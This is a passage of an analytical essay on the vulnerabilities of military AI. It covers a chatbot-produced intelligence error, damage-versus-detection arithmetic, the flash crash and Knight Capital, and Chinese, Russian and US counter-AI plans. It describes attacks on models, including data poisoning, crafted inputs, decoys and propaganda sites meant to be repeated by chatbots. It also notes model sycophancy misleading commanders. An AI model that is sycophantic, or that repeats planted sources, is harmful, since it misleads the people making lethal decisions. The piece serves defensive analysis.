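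An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that the analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report. Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called off the operation.

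Many outlets have repeated the story, but all of them rely on CNN's report, which cites four unnamed sources. The military commands involved did not respond to questions. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Some retellings also add details. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* says the supposed components were going to Iran, but AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* notes that CNN did not specify the ship's destination.

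If the account is right, the analyst relied on the chatbot but did not depend on it, since people can read a cargo manifest without help. The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first, because it made a guess look like finished intelligence and gave readers further up the chain no visible reason to doubt it. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* reports that one of CNN's sources said such errors had happened before, and that several sources thought younger analysts were especially likely to trust the tools without enough questioning. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* adds that the US government has no single standard for verifying the tools' output.

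No enemy caused this error or the Patriot accidents, so they show only where an attacker could get in. Someone who wanted to provoke a boarding might plant a misleading manifest where American analysts would collect it, then rely on the chatbot and the report format to mislead officials. The attacker would still have to get past the review that stopped the real operation. Officials had time for that review because boarding a ship takes hours to prepare, but a Patriot crew has far less time to decide whether to fire.

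### Schneider's paradox

The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider gave the general problem a name, the capability/vulnerability paradox, in work on digital warfare that predates the current military use of AI. Her main concern was whether such weaknesses tempt states to strike first. The part that concerns dependence can be set out in four steps:

1. A technology makes a force more effective, so the force adopts it.
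2. The force reorganises itself around the technology until it can no longer fight acceptably without it.
3. An enemy can reach the technology and disrupt it.
4. The more the technology has done for the force, the more an enemy therefore gains by disrupting it.

If officials and contractors are right, the figures on Maven support the first step and also suggest how much depends on the second. Suppose that Maven raises the number of strikes from 100 a day to 1,000. A force that has kept its old staff and procedures would fall back to about 100 if it lost the system. A force that has cut its targeting staff from 2,000 to 20 might manage only one strike a day, assuming that output without the software is proportional to staff. That assumption is crude, but the staff cuts could clearly matter at least as much as the loss of the software.

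The third step has the least evidence. Maven draws on many sources, 179 in Central Command's version in 2024, according to Manson. Each is a possible way in for an attacker, but a false report from one may conflict with reports from the others. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* argues that military AI brings no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks. The consequences of interference do change, however, once a system has become critical to operations.

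The main objection to the paradox is that forces can keep manual skills and older systems. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, partly for fear of attacks on satellite navigation. The Atlantic Council similarly recommends that NATO be able to pass information over secondary systems that staff have practiced using. If the fallback is good enough, the second step of the paradox fails, because the force relies on its software without depending on it.

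Keeping a manual method as a backup works best where that method is slow but sufficient. A ship can cross an ocean navigating by the stars, but no manual method will stop a salvo of ballistic missiles, though a second, separately built automatic system might. For targeting cells, the difficulty is mostly money and practice. The Atlantic Council warns that people lose skills as they delegate tasks to machines, and an army that adopted Maven to save staff is unlikely to keep 2,000 people in training for work that 20 can do with it. It could still keep enough trained people to handle the most urgent targets.

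The older arrangement also had weaknesses. A headquarters of 2,000 people is easier to find and bomb than a cell of 20. The paradox explains why an enemy would want to attack Maven, but it does not mean that US forces were safer without it. Umpires could measure the dependence directly by switching Maven off for a day during an exercise, but none of the published figures comes from such a test.

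## Why one successful attack can now cost more

A system corrupted by an attack may keep running, and the harm then depends on how much it does before someone intervenes. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) therefore separates the probability that an automated weapon fails from its damage potential, the harm it can do before a person corrects it.

The expected damage from an attack can rise even as its chance of success falls. Suppose better training halves the chance that an attack on a targeting model succeeds, from 10 percent to 5. If the force also gives the model fifty times as many decisions to make and changes nothing else, the expected damage is 25 times what it was.

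Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps giving correct outputs under attack, and it mainly lowers the probability that an attack succeeds. Resilience, the degree to which a force keeps working after one of its models has failed, mainly reduces the damage when an attack does succeed. Lohn advises defenders to assume that attackers will compromise some parts of a machine learning system, and to build in enough redundancy to limit the damage.

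### The damage formula

For a system that makes many similar decisions, Scharre's idea reduces to a simple product:

damage before correction = decisions per hour × share affected × hours until detection × cost of each wrong decision

This assumes that someone stops the system as soon as they notice the fault. If stopping it takes longer, the extra time counts too.

Automation increases the number of decisions a force can make per hour, but physical limits restrict how many it can carry out. Scharre counts a weapon's magazine (the ammunition it carries) and its geographic reach as part of its damage potential. A model that proposes 500 targets an hour cannot cause 500 strikes an hour if the force has only 40 bombs ready.

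The share of decisions an attack affects depends on how many of them rely on what the attacker has corrupted. A backdoor triggered by one painted panel spoils a few decisions, while a false map that the software consults for every target could spoil most of them. Homeland Security Newswire points out that decision-support systems generally work better with more data, which encourages armed forces to mix secret intelligence with commercial and public sources. Corrupting one of those sources can then affect many decisions at once.

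An attack takes longer to detect when wrong outputs look ordinary, when results come back late or never, and when staff trust the software too much to check it. Dependence on the system also delays the response, because a commander who cannot do the work without it will hesitate to stop it on suspicion alone.

A wrong decision can do more harm when the system has more authority and more destructive weapons. Scharre writes that a bomber with 2,000-pound bombs is a greater hazard than a robot with a taser. A weapon that targets people also endangers civilians more than one that targets only tanks or radars. An attacker can choose which decisions to corrupt, so the resulting errors may do much more harm than the ones the software makes by accident.

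### Fifty times faster

Suppose that a targeting cell makes 10 decisions an hour, that an attack corrupts 10 percent of them, and that the cell takes two hours to notice. The number of wrong decisions is

10 × 0.10 × 2 = 2

The cell then adopts software that handles 500 decisions an hour. If nothing else changes, the same attack produces

500 × 0.10 × 2 = 100

To get back to two wrong decisions, the cell would have to notice the attack within 2 / (500 × 0.10) = 0.04 hours, or 2.4 minutes.

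The attack is no more likely to succeed than before, and the same share of decisions is wrong. In those two hours the faster cell also makes 900 correct decisions, while the slower one makes 18. A commander might accept more errors in return for more correct decisions if the errors only waste bombs, but not if they kill friendly troops or civilians.

Detection could still take two hours if officers check the same number of decisions as the cell speeds up. Suppose they check five an hour, chosen at random, and always recognise a wrong one. Since a tenth of the decisions are wrong, they find an error every two hours on average, whether the cell makes 10 decisions an hour or 500. To find one every 2.4 minutes on average, they would have to check 250 an hour. If each check takes three minutes, five checks an hour take up a quarter of one officer's time, while 250 would need 12 or 13 officers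 working full time. Faster decisions therefore increase the damage unless checking increases in proportion, which is unlikely in an army that bought the software to save staff.

### Twenty sites and one model

An attack can also affect a larger share of units because many of them use the same model. Scharre describes eight American F-22 fighters whose computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Having eight aircraft gave no protection because they all ran the same software. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause disables many units at once.

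Suppose that 20 air-defence sites each face a 5 percent chance that an enemy compromises their model. If each site has its own model and the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more sites fail is about 1 in 90 million. If all 20 share one model, the chance that all 20 fail together is 5 percent. The results are less obvious for arrangements between these two.

| Separate models | Expected number of failed sites | Chance that ten or more fail | Chance that all 20 fail |
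|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (one per site) | 1 | About 1 in 90 million | Practically zero |
| 4 (five sites each) | 1 | 1.4% | 1 in 160,000 |
| 2 (ten sites each) | 1 | 9.8% | 1 in 400 |
| 1 (all sites) | 1 | 5% | 5% |

The expected number of failures is one in every row, so sharing a model does no harm on average. It even makes failures less frequent, since at least one site fails 5 percent of the time with a shared model and 64 percent of the time with 20 separate ones. But sharing makes it much more likely that all 20 sites fail together, which matters if losing 20 sites is more than 20 times as bad as losing one. This is probably true for air defence. If neighbouring sites can cover for up to five that have failed, an attack of this kind leaves a gap about once in 3,000 attempts with independent models and once in 20 with a shared model.

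Real models are unlikely to fail independently, because an attack that works on one often works on others trained on similar data. If half of each site's 5 percent risk came from a weakness common to all 20 models, the chance of losing ten or more would be about 1 in 40 instead of 1 in 90 million.

The 2011 disaster at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant shows that a common cause of failure can go unnoticed. The plant had 13 backup generators, but 12 failed when waves of more than 40 feet came over its 30-foot flood walls. Having so many generators protected the plant against mechanical breakdowns but was almost no help in a flood. Similarly, 20 models from different companies would offer little protection if all had been trained on the same poisoned archive.

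### The flash crash and Knight Capital

Finance has the best records of what fast automated errors cost. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down more than 4 percent, fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. In a joint report, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the futures regulator counted more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60 percent away from their values moments before, including some at a penny a share and others at $100,000.

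The regulators traced this "flash crash" to a program selling a large number of E-Minis, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The program ignored price and time, and in 20 minutes made a sale that would normally take several hours. Other programs bought the contracts and passed them back and forth. Prices fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes, according to passages of the report quoted in Mother Jones (2010). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second, did not change their trading pattern as prices dropped.

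Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for CME Group, the exchange's owner, described a fall of 12.75 points, a little over 1 percent, in about half a second. No human supervisor could have reacted in that time. An automatic safeguard then halted trading in the contract for five seconds. After trading resumed, the price rose by more than 40 points in three minutes, CME Group told regulators.

Researchers still dispute the cause of the crash. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market that day, and the futures regulator's head of enforcement said he was "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance in orders that contributed to the crash. Scharre thinks several causes probably combined. If the trader played a part, the crash is a rare public case of an outsider profiting from the predictable behaviour of other people's automated systems.

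The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) documents a simpler failure at Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. In July 2012, Knight was installing new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that switched the old code on. On 1 August, the server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

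In the terms of the formula, Knight made about 89,000 wrong trades a minute at an average cost of roughly $115 each. A single error of that size would hardly have mattered. The rate and the 45 minutes made it a disaster, and Knight had several chances to shorten those minutes:

- An internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the fault, starting an hour and a half before the market opened. Nobody had designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
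- The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it.
- The program for monitoring risk did not raise alarms or display the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy.
- Staff tried to undo the change by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. This switched on the old code there too.

### Where the comparison with war fails

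The programs in both cases followed written rules and were not trained models, and nobody attacked Knight. The cases are therefore evidence of how damage builds up after a failure, but not of how often an enemy could cause one.

Most military targeting is much slower than share trading. Knight's servers made nearly 1,500 trades a second, whereas even Maven's reported pace at the start of the war with Iran was less than one target a minute. The supply of bombs and aircraft limits the pace of strikes, and officers still approve them. A force could approach Knight's speed in network defence, where software might block or disconnect thousands of machines before anyone noticed.

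In other respects, mistakes are harder to contain and reverse in war than in financial markets. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of the flash crash that evening, and the main indices ended the day only about 3 percent lower, but nobody can undo a missile strike. Traders could also watch prices collapse on their screens, while a force may wait days to learn what it hit. Regulators can halt trading for everybody, but in war, Scharre writes, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". An enemy who sees that a force has paused its software may attack then.

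### Three reasons to expect less damage

An attack may work only once, because after a force discovers it, analysts can retrain the model on examples of it. An attacker who has spent months on a method may therefore not want to reveal it for a small gain. This should make such attacks rarer, but it does little to limit the damage from the first one, which comes before discovery. It also gives the attacker a reason to wait until the stakes are high, though an update to the model may make the attack useless in the meantime. However, Lohn judged in 2020 that retraining a model generally costs more than finding a new attack, so an enemy who has lost one method may soon have another.

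Automation can also speed up detection. The SEC said Knight lacked a safeguard that compared the orders leaving its servers with those coming in. Such a program might have stopped the trading within seconds, without diagnosing the fault, because 212 incoming orders were producing millions of outgoing ones. Military software could run similar checks for duplicated targets or a sudden jump in the number of vehicles it reports. But an attack that hides a few real vehicles, or relabels a few civilian ones, may not leave such a mismatch. Software can find those errors quickly only if it can check its results against another source, such as a second sensor or a prompt report from the ground.

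A model shared by many sites also justifies more protection. An army that maintains one model for 20 sites can spend as much on securing it as it would have spent on securing 20 models. If that lowers the shared model's chance of compromise from 5 percent to 1 percent, the chance of losing all 20 sites falls equally, and the expected number of failed sites drops from one to 0.2. A force that could not secure 20 models properly may therefore do better to share one.

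But the enemy will also spend more on attacking a target that opens 20 sites at once, and defenders do not always protect what matters most. The servers that ruined Knight carried at least 1 percent of all trading in listed American shares, yet the firm had no written rule requiring a second technician to check the installation. A different error had cost Knight nearly $7.5 million the year before, but the firm fixed only that problem and did not ask whether its other systems could make similar mistakes.

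### What the remedies cost

Most of the remedies engineers propose act on one factor in the formula, so each one's effect can be estimated. The table starts with the faster targeting cell, which makes 100 wrong decisions before it notices the attack. The figures are illustrative.

| Remedy | Wrong decisions before detection | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | None |
| Limit of 100 decisions an hour | 20 | Four-fifths of the speed |
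| A second sensor that contradicts 80% of the false decisions | 20 | Delay, and the loss of real targets that the sensor misses |
| 50 human checks an hour instead of 5 | 10 | Two or three officers working full time |
| Limit of 100 an hour and 50 checks an hour | 2 | Both costs |

Because the factors multiply, modest remedies achieve much more together than alone. The cell in the last row makes no more wrong decisions than the original manual cell but works ten times as fast.

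#### Rate limits

A fixed limit slows a system every day to guard against a rare event. A circuit breaker halts the system only when something looks abnormal, so it slows ordinary use less. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania proposes a military version that would automatically narrow what AI may do when the intensity of fighting passes a set threshold.

Prices recovered from the flash crash after a pause of only five seconds, which is encouraging evidence for circuit breakers. But FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a later advisory committee thought five seconds might be too short next time. A battlefield breaker would also tend to trip when the fighting is heaviest, which is when a force most needs the software's speed. An enemy who knew the threshold could cross it to shut the software down. Armed forces would probably do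 better to tie the breaker to signs of error, such as conflicting sensor readings, than to the intensity of fighting.

#### Human checks

Defense One (2015) describes a person in the decision process as a "human circuit breaker". During the Kosovo war in 1999, the crew of an American F-15E were steering a bomb towards a suspected Serbian radar when the picture from the bomb's nose cleared and they saw what looked like a church steeple. They had about 12 seconds to react, and with three left they steered the bomb into an empty field.

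This check worked because the crew had fresh information that the planners lacked. The operator who approved the Patriot's attack on the British Tornado in 2003 had only the machine's own identification, and accepted it. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) concludes that teaming people with machines would not by itself prevent unintended harm from autonomous weapons.

People can still limit the damage after a first mistake. Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in that war hit friendly aircraft, and Scharre argues that a battery nobody could halt might have shot down many more. In the American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells over military bases, software draws no-fire zones around friendly aircraft more precisely than a person could, and an operator confirms each target before the system fires. Confirmation takes a few moments per shot, which is acceptable against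 a mortar shell but less so when dozens of missiles arrive together.

#### Independent sensors and varied models

A second sensor lowers the share of decisions affected, and each disagreement between the sensors is also a sign that something is wrong, so the table probably understates the second sensor's value. But if that sensor fails to confirm a tenth of the real targets, the cell loses 45 of its 450 correct decisions an hour.

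Varied models protect against losing every site at once, but each usually learns from less data and so loses some accuracy, as RAND's shelved models did. Variety also multiplies the work of testing and updating. A force that can maintain only two models is 20 times less likely to lose all its sites than with one model, but about twice as likely to lose at least half of them, because a failure in either model is enough.

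#### Rollback and practised fallback

Rolling back to an earlier version of the software can end a fault sooner after it is noticed, but the older version is usually less accurate, and the enemy may already know how to fool it. If the attacker poisoned the training data, the force also has to go back to a version from before the poisoning, and may not know when that was. Knight's staff made matters worse by rolling back before they had found the cause. Disconnecting the servers would have been safer, and the SEC criticised the firm for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to do that.

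Crews also need to practice using a safe mode. After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, crews kept their batteries on standby to prevent them from firing automatically. Nine days later a false missile track appeared on one crew's screen, probably because of electromagnetic interference, and the operator brought the battery to "ready" as a precaution. Because the battery was in automatic-fire mode, this caused it to fire, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18. In Scharre's account, the operator either did not know about the mode or had forgotten it under pressure.

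Practising a manual fallback takes training time, and a targeting cell must accept perhaps 10 decisions an hour while the software is off. But the practice makes every other remedy easier to use. A commander who knows that the cell can work by hand for an afternoon can stop the software at the first odd result, because a false alarm will only slow the work for that afternoon.

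## What China, Russia and the United States are doing

Public evidence about attacks on military AI comes from what armed forces write, what they buy, and what others have seen them do. Their writing shows which ideas interest officers, and their purchases show that someone will pay to try them. Only use in war can show that a method works against a real enemy, and even then it may have worked by fooling people or jamming radios rather than by exploiting a weakness in a model. The difference between these kinds of evidence matters most for China, which has written a great deal on the subject but has not fought a war in over four decades.

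### China's scheme for "counter-AI warfare"

In 2020 Xi Jinping, China's leader, described the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) as three steps. Mechanisation supplies modern weapons, informatisation links them and collects their data, and "intelligentisation" uses AI to manage the data and speed up decisions. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles that Chinese military journals and newspapers published between January 2024 and July 2025. Many were about using AI to speed up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

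Chinese officers expect their opponents to do the same, and some write about how to stop them. In May 2025, PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, described how to attack three parts of an enemy's AI. The first two columns of the table below follow the summary in Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, by Peter Singer and Tye Graham. The third adds what an attacker would need.

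| Part attacked | Methods in the scheme | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Coatings and emitters that give one vehicle the radar, heat or visual signature of another; junk or corrupted data | Control of its own vehicles, or a way into the enemy's data |
| Algorithms | Crafted inputs; interference with the reward signals that guide a model | Knowledge of the model, or a good substitute for it |
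| Computing power | Strikes and cyberattacks on data centres and links; floods of electromagnetic noise | Missiles, intruders or transmitters |

PLA Daily argued that the most reliable way to "break intelligence" was to attack data, algorithms and computing power at once. Some of these are easier to attack than others. A missile will stop a data centre whatever software it runs, and making one vehicle look like another is an extension of ordinary camouflage. Only the attacks on algorithms closely resemble the laboratory research, and an army facing a secret American model may not know enough to carry them out. China could therefore carry out much of the plan without learning how the model works. That makes the plan more credible, but it also means the plan is weaker evidence that China can exploit the way models learn.

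The scheme also fits older Chinese ideas. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) cites the Pentagon's view that China's main theory of war is to paralyse an opponent by striking critical points such as sensors, communication networks and command systems. Counter-AI adds models and the computers that run them to that list. An article in PLA Daily (2020) had already warned that algorithms built on big data were vulnerable to poisoned data, and that armies at war routinely break into and damage each other's systems.

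*PLA Watch #5* (Morris, Gao and Wei, 2025), an Asia Society newsletter, describes another call in PLA Daily that May for "anti-AI warfare", on the grounds that opponents such as the United States would rely heavily on AI. Newspaper articles are non-binding proposals, however. At the time of Bresnick's (2024) survey of Chinese military writing, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, the PLA had released no official guidance on how it meant to fight an intelligentised war.

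### Decoy guns at Zhurihe

Chinese units have rehearsed part of the scheme at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. According to Defense One, Red Force's commander prepared for one night exercise by setting out decoy guns and devices that imitated the signatures of real units and troops. The sensors and AI-assisted targeting of Blue Force, which plays the enemy, selected the decoys, and Blue gave away its own positions by firing at them. Blue appeared to have destroyed Red's artillery, but when its guns began to move to avoid return fire, the controllers halted the exercise and revealed that Blue had already lost more than half its fire units.

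Defense One does not date the exercise or establish how much the AI contributed to Blue's defeat. Human spotters might have been fooled by the same decoys, and Defense One mentions no rerun in which people chose targets from the same sensor data. The controllers also decided which guns counted as destroyed. Still, the exercise illustrates a hazard of automation. Software that quickly turns detections into fire will also quickly expose the guns if the detections are false.

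The PLA also trains its own forces to deal with decoys. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment added false targets to its drills so that pilots had to tell them from real ones. In a 2024 study, Chinese researchers worked out how an underwater drone could ignore acoustic decoys while attacking a ship. Pei and Shi (2026), of China's National Defence University, predict a "spear and shield" spiral between drones and the AI used to stop them.

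Chinese companies sell equipment for both sides of this contest. Defense One lists camouflage that hides radar, infrared and visual signatures, and a full-size inflatable radar vehicle with remote-controlled moving parts. It also lists software such as RealAI's RealSafe, which automatically builds test cases to fool a model. RealAI markets this as a defence, but an attacker could run the same kind of program against a substitute for an enemy's model. These sales descriptions don't show how well the products work or whether the PLA has bought them.

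### What the PLA asks companies to build

Purchasing records show more directly what the PLA wants. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 to attract bids from Chinese companies.

Several of these requests concern deception and interference. The PLA wanted software to recognise camouflaged people, tools to detect and disrupt satellite communications, a library of jamming algorithms, and algorithms to counter an enemy's jamming. It also asked for an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and replace faces in videos. It separately requested software to detect deepfakes, with four detection models and three datasets for testing them.

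The PLA purchase requests that Probasco and colleagues describe differ from the newspaper scheme. They are mostly for seeing through an enemy's deception, jamming signals and influencing people. They show little sign of a market for tools that fool or poison an enemy's models, but the study used only public documents, and the PLA would probably keep such purchases secret.

Some of the systems the PLA requested would also give China's enemies new ways to attack. The PLA asked for decision-support systems that gather news, social media posts and business data from the web to predict unrest and political tension. Anyone who can publish on the web can try to mislead such a system. The PLA also asked for software to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles (about 320 kilometres). An attacker who corrupted that software might affect all the aircraft.

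Most of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so many were probably trials. Probasco and colleagues point out that a request does not show whether anyone built a working system or whether the PLA adopted it. Outsiders will find the study hard to check because the documents are no longer online and the researchers withheld references to individual documents.

Haver (2025) judges in *Artificial Eyes*, a report from the security company Recorded Future, that the PLA has likely bought generative AI for intelligence work. Haver also judges that the PLA and China's defence industry have very likely built intelligence tools on AI models, including foreign ones. If the developer of such a model has published it, a foreign attacker can study it in full before attacking the Chinese version.

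### Chinese doubts about AI and about commanders

Chinese specialists know that their own systems are vulnerable to attack. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, and 59 of them discussed obstacles to adopting military AI and related technologies. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59. Some warned that adversarial examples could deceive neural networks, or that an enemy could contaminate training data until a system became unusable. Others worried that an army cannot know whether an enemy is already inside its networks, and that larger stores of data are harder to protect.

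Data was a particular worry. Experts at a naval academy complained that some military records still existed only on paper. China has no data from recent combat to train its models on, and several writers thought its exercises lacked the scale and intensity of war. Some added that even data from a real battle would be hard to label reliably, because the enemy would be trying to deceive.

This last point is a problem for RAND's proposal that American forces retrain models on decoys after uncovering them. An army that has not uncovered a decoy may label it as a real gun and so train the model to repeat the mistake.

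Most of the experts in Bresnick's study thought that the United States was ahead in military AI. Their worries had changed little by 2024 and 2025, when Wang and colleagues found Chinese writers still discussing scarce data, backdoors and commanders who understood too little about AI. They also found concern about "information cocoons", in which software gives people only what agrees with their existing views.

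Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* that PLA Daily called sycophancy a "severe threat" to military decisions. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is plainly wrong. A commander who asks a sycophantic model about a plan he already favours may mistake its agreement for independent support.

PLA Daily also warned in April 2025 that commanders could become dependent on technology. According to Defense One, the proposed remedy was to add deception to simulations and to run war games in which officers practise spotting bad advice and overriding it. Instructors could then see when an officer overrode a wrong algorithm and ask why. Morris and colleagues found PLA writers complaining that some officers relied too much on automated systems while many others still went by intuition.

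The PLA may depend on software for a different reason from the US military. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officers, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2025) argues that China uses AI war games and predictive models as a substitute for combat experience. An American headquarters that adopts Maven risks losing skilled staff, while a Chinese headquarters may never have had officers with the experience to take over when the software fails or to notice that its advice is wrong. The software could still lead to better decisions than those officers would have made alone.

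These writings are better evidence of awareness than of how well Chinese systems work. Bresnick warns that their authors may censor themselves and may not know about the newest systems. Despite the doubts, Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that PLA Daily urged the army to speed up its integration of AI after seeing how the United States and Israel used it against Iran.

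### Russia's jamming, decoys and drones

The most useful evidence about Russia comes from the war in Ukraine. Russian jamming helped push Ukrainian developers towards machine vision, and it also made older guided weapons less accurate. In May 2024 the Washington Post reported, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments, that fewer than one in ten Excalibur shells were hitting their targets. Excalibur is an American artillery round that steers by satellite signals and doesn't use machine learning, so its failures are strong evidence that Russia is good at electronic warfare, but they don't show whether it can attack machine learning models.

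Russia also launches cheap decoys alongside the Shahed drones it sends against Ukrainian cities. One decoy, the Gerbera, is a light foam and plywood aircraft that can carry a reflector to look larger on radar. Decoys draw fire and use up interceptors whether a person or a model chooses the targets. An automated defence would waste more interceptors on them only if it mistook them for attack drones more often than a person would, or fired more readily.

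Russia is also putting models on its drones. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service reported that a Russian strike drone, the V2U, could find and choose targets using AI, and navigated mainly by comparing its camera's view with stored images of the terrain. The report comes from a government at war with Russia, and examining a crashed drone doesn't show how well it chose its targets. If the report is right, Ukraine can now recover Russian models from wreckage, as Russia can recover Ukrainian ones.

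### The Pravda network

A Russian propaganda operation may already be influencing AI systems through the text they draw on. The Pravda network is a large set of websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites were awkward for people to use, the project suggested that they might really be meant for the programs that collect text for language models, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

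The following month NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers.

In August 2025 Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues challenged this conclusion in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. In their own test of four chatbots, about 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and about 8 percent referred to the network's sites. Most of these references appeared in answers on subjects that reputable outlets had hardly covered, and the researchers concluded that the lack of coverage explained the references better than deliberate manipulation did. Some of NewsGuard's prompts were also worded as if the false claim were true, or as if the user were trying to spread it, which makes a false answer more likely.

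The dispute is partly about how the text reaches the chatbot. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a page can affect the answer without being in the training data. If nobody else has written about the subject, one page may be enough to do this, and publishing millions more would add little. This weakness exists whether or not the network's owners planned to exploit it. An enemy could also invent an event that no reputable outlet would have reason to cover, so that its own pages were the only ones on the subject.

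Neither test involved a military system, but both are relevant to any headquarters whose staff use a chatbot that reads the open web. The American analyst who asked about the Chinese ship may have used one.

### The American strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued three coordinated memoranda on AI, data and innovation. Secretary Pete Hegseth followed with a speech three days later, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

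In the AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He tells the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend. The memorandum doesn't define the word, and officials also use it to mean agreement between offices, so Hegseth may not mean it in the technical sense. In either sense, he is telling staff to tolerate more risk for the sake of speed.

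The practical orders are clearer:

- The department must be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and this becomes a primary criterion for buying them.
- Officials must remove "blockers", among them delays in testing, certification and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks. A monthly board can waive any requirement that the law does not impose.
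- Any office that refuses a data request from the Chief Digital and AI Office must justify the refusal within seven days.
- Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a review of their funding.

The strategy also requires measuring how fast units deploy AI, how much they use it and how it affects their missions. The unclassified text sets no measure of robustness and does not mention poisoned data or adversarial examples, though a classified annex may do so. The strategy does include counter-AI work through Swarm Forge, one of its seven leading projects, which is to test new ways of fighting "with and against AI-enabled capabilities".

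Some of these orders could improve security. Hegseth wants updates "faster than the enemy can adapt", and systems whose components another supplier can replace. An enemy who steals a model gains less if the department replaces it a month later, and a force that can swap models quickly will recover from an attack sooner.

But 30 days leaves little time to test each new model for weaknesses, and an attack that worked on the old model may also work on its replacement. The strategy also aims to give all three million of the department's staff access to leading commercial models through a service called GenAI.mil. A flaw in a popular model or a widely shared data source could then affect many offices at once.

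The order about exercises could discourage units from practising without AI, but it doesn't have to. An exercise in which umpires switch off the software halfway through would still make meaningful use of AI.

### Fewer testers, new security laws and offensive tools

The Pentagon's independent testing office had already shrunk before the strategy came out. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. He expected to save $300 million a year. The armed services run most tests themselves, so testing continues, but fewer people outside the programmes now check the results. To counter China's scheme, Defense One recommends structured red-teaming and rigorous testing, and it counts the office's guidance among the tools the United States already has.

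Congress has meanwhile added security duties through the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act requires a department-wide policy for protecting AI systems from threats such as model tampering, prompt injection and model theft, and a security framework for companies that supply AI to the department. It also restricts the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Hegseth's board cannot waive these duties, because they are in law, but it might be able to waive individual rules that the department writes to carry them out.

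DARPA's SABER programme, which tests attacks on battlefield AI outdoors, is the clearest public example of American spending on counter-AI. Other reported projects use AI for ordinary hacking. According to press reports, there are plans for AI tools that would look for weaknesses in Chinese infrastructure, and the National Security Agency has tested Anthropic's Mythos model during the Pentagon's dispute with the company. The targets of such tools need not contain AI models, but they could include the servers that run military AI.

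| State | What it says | What it buys or builds | What others have seen it do |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | PLA Daily urges attacks on data, algorithms and computing power; experts doubt their own systems | Requests for jamming, de-camouflage and deepfake tools, with adoption unknown | Decoys in exercises; no test in war |
| Russia | Best known from its conduct in Ukraine, not from published plans | Decoys and drones with onboard AI | Jamming and decoys in war; propaganda that some chatbots repeat, with the intent in dispute |
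| United States | "Speed wins", even with "imperfect alignment" | Commercial models within 30 days of release; SABER's field tests | AI-assisted targeting in Iran; no publicly confirmed attack on a rival's model |

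## How rivalry changes the incentives to deploy, secure and attack

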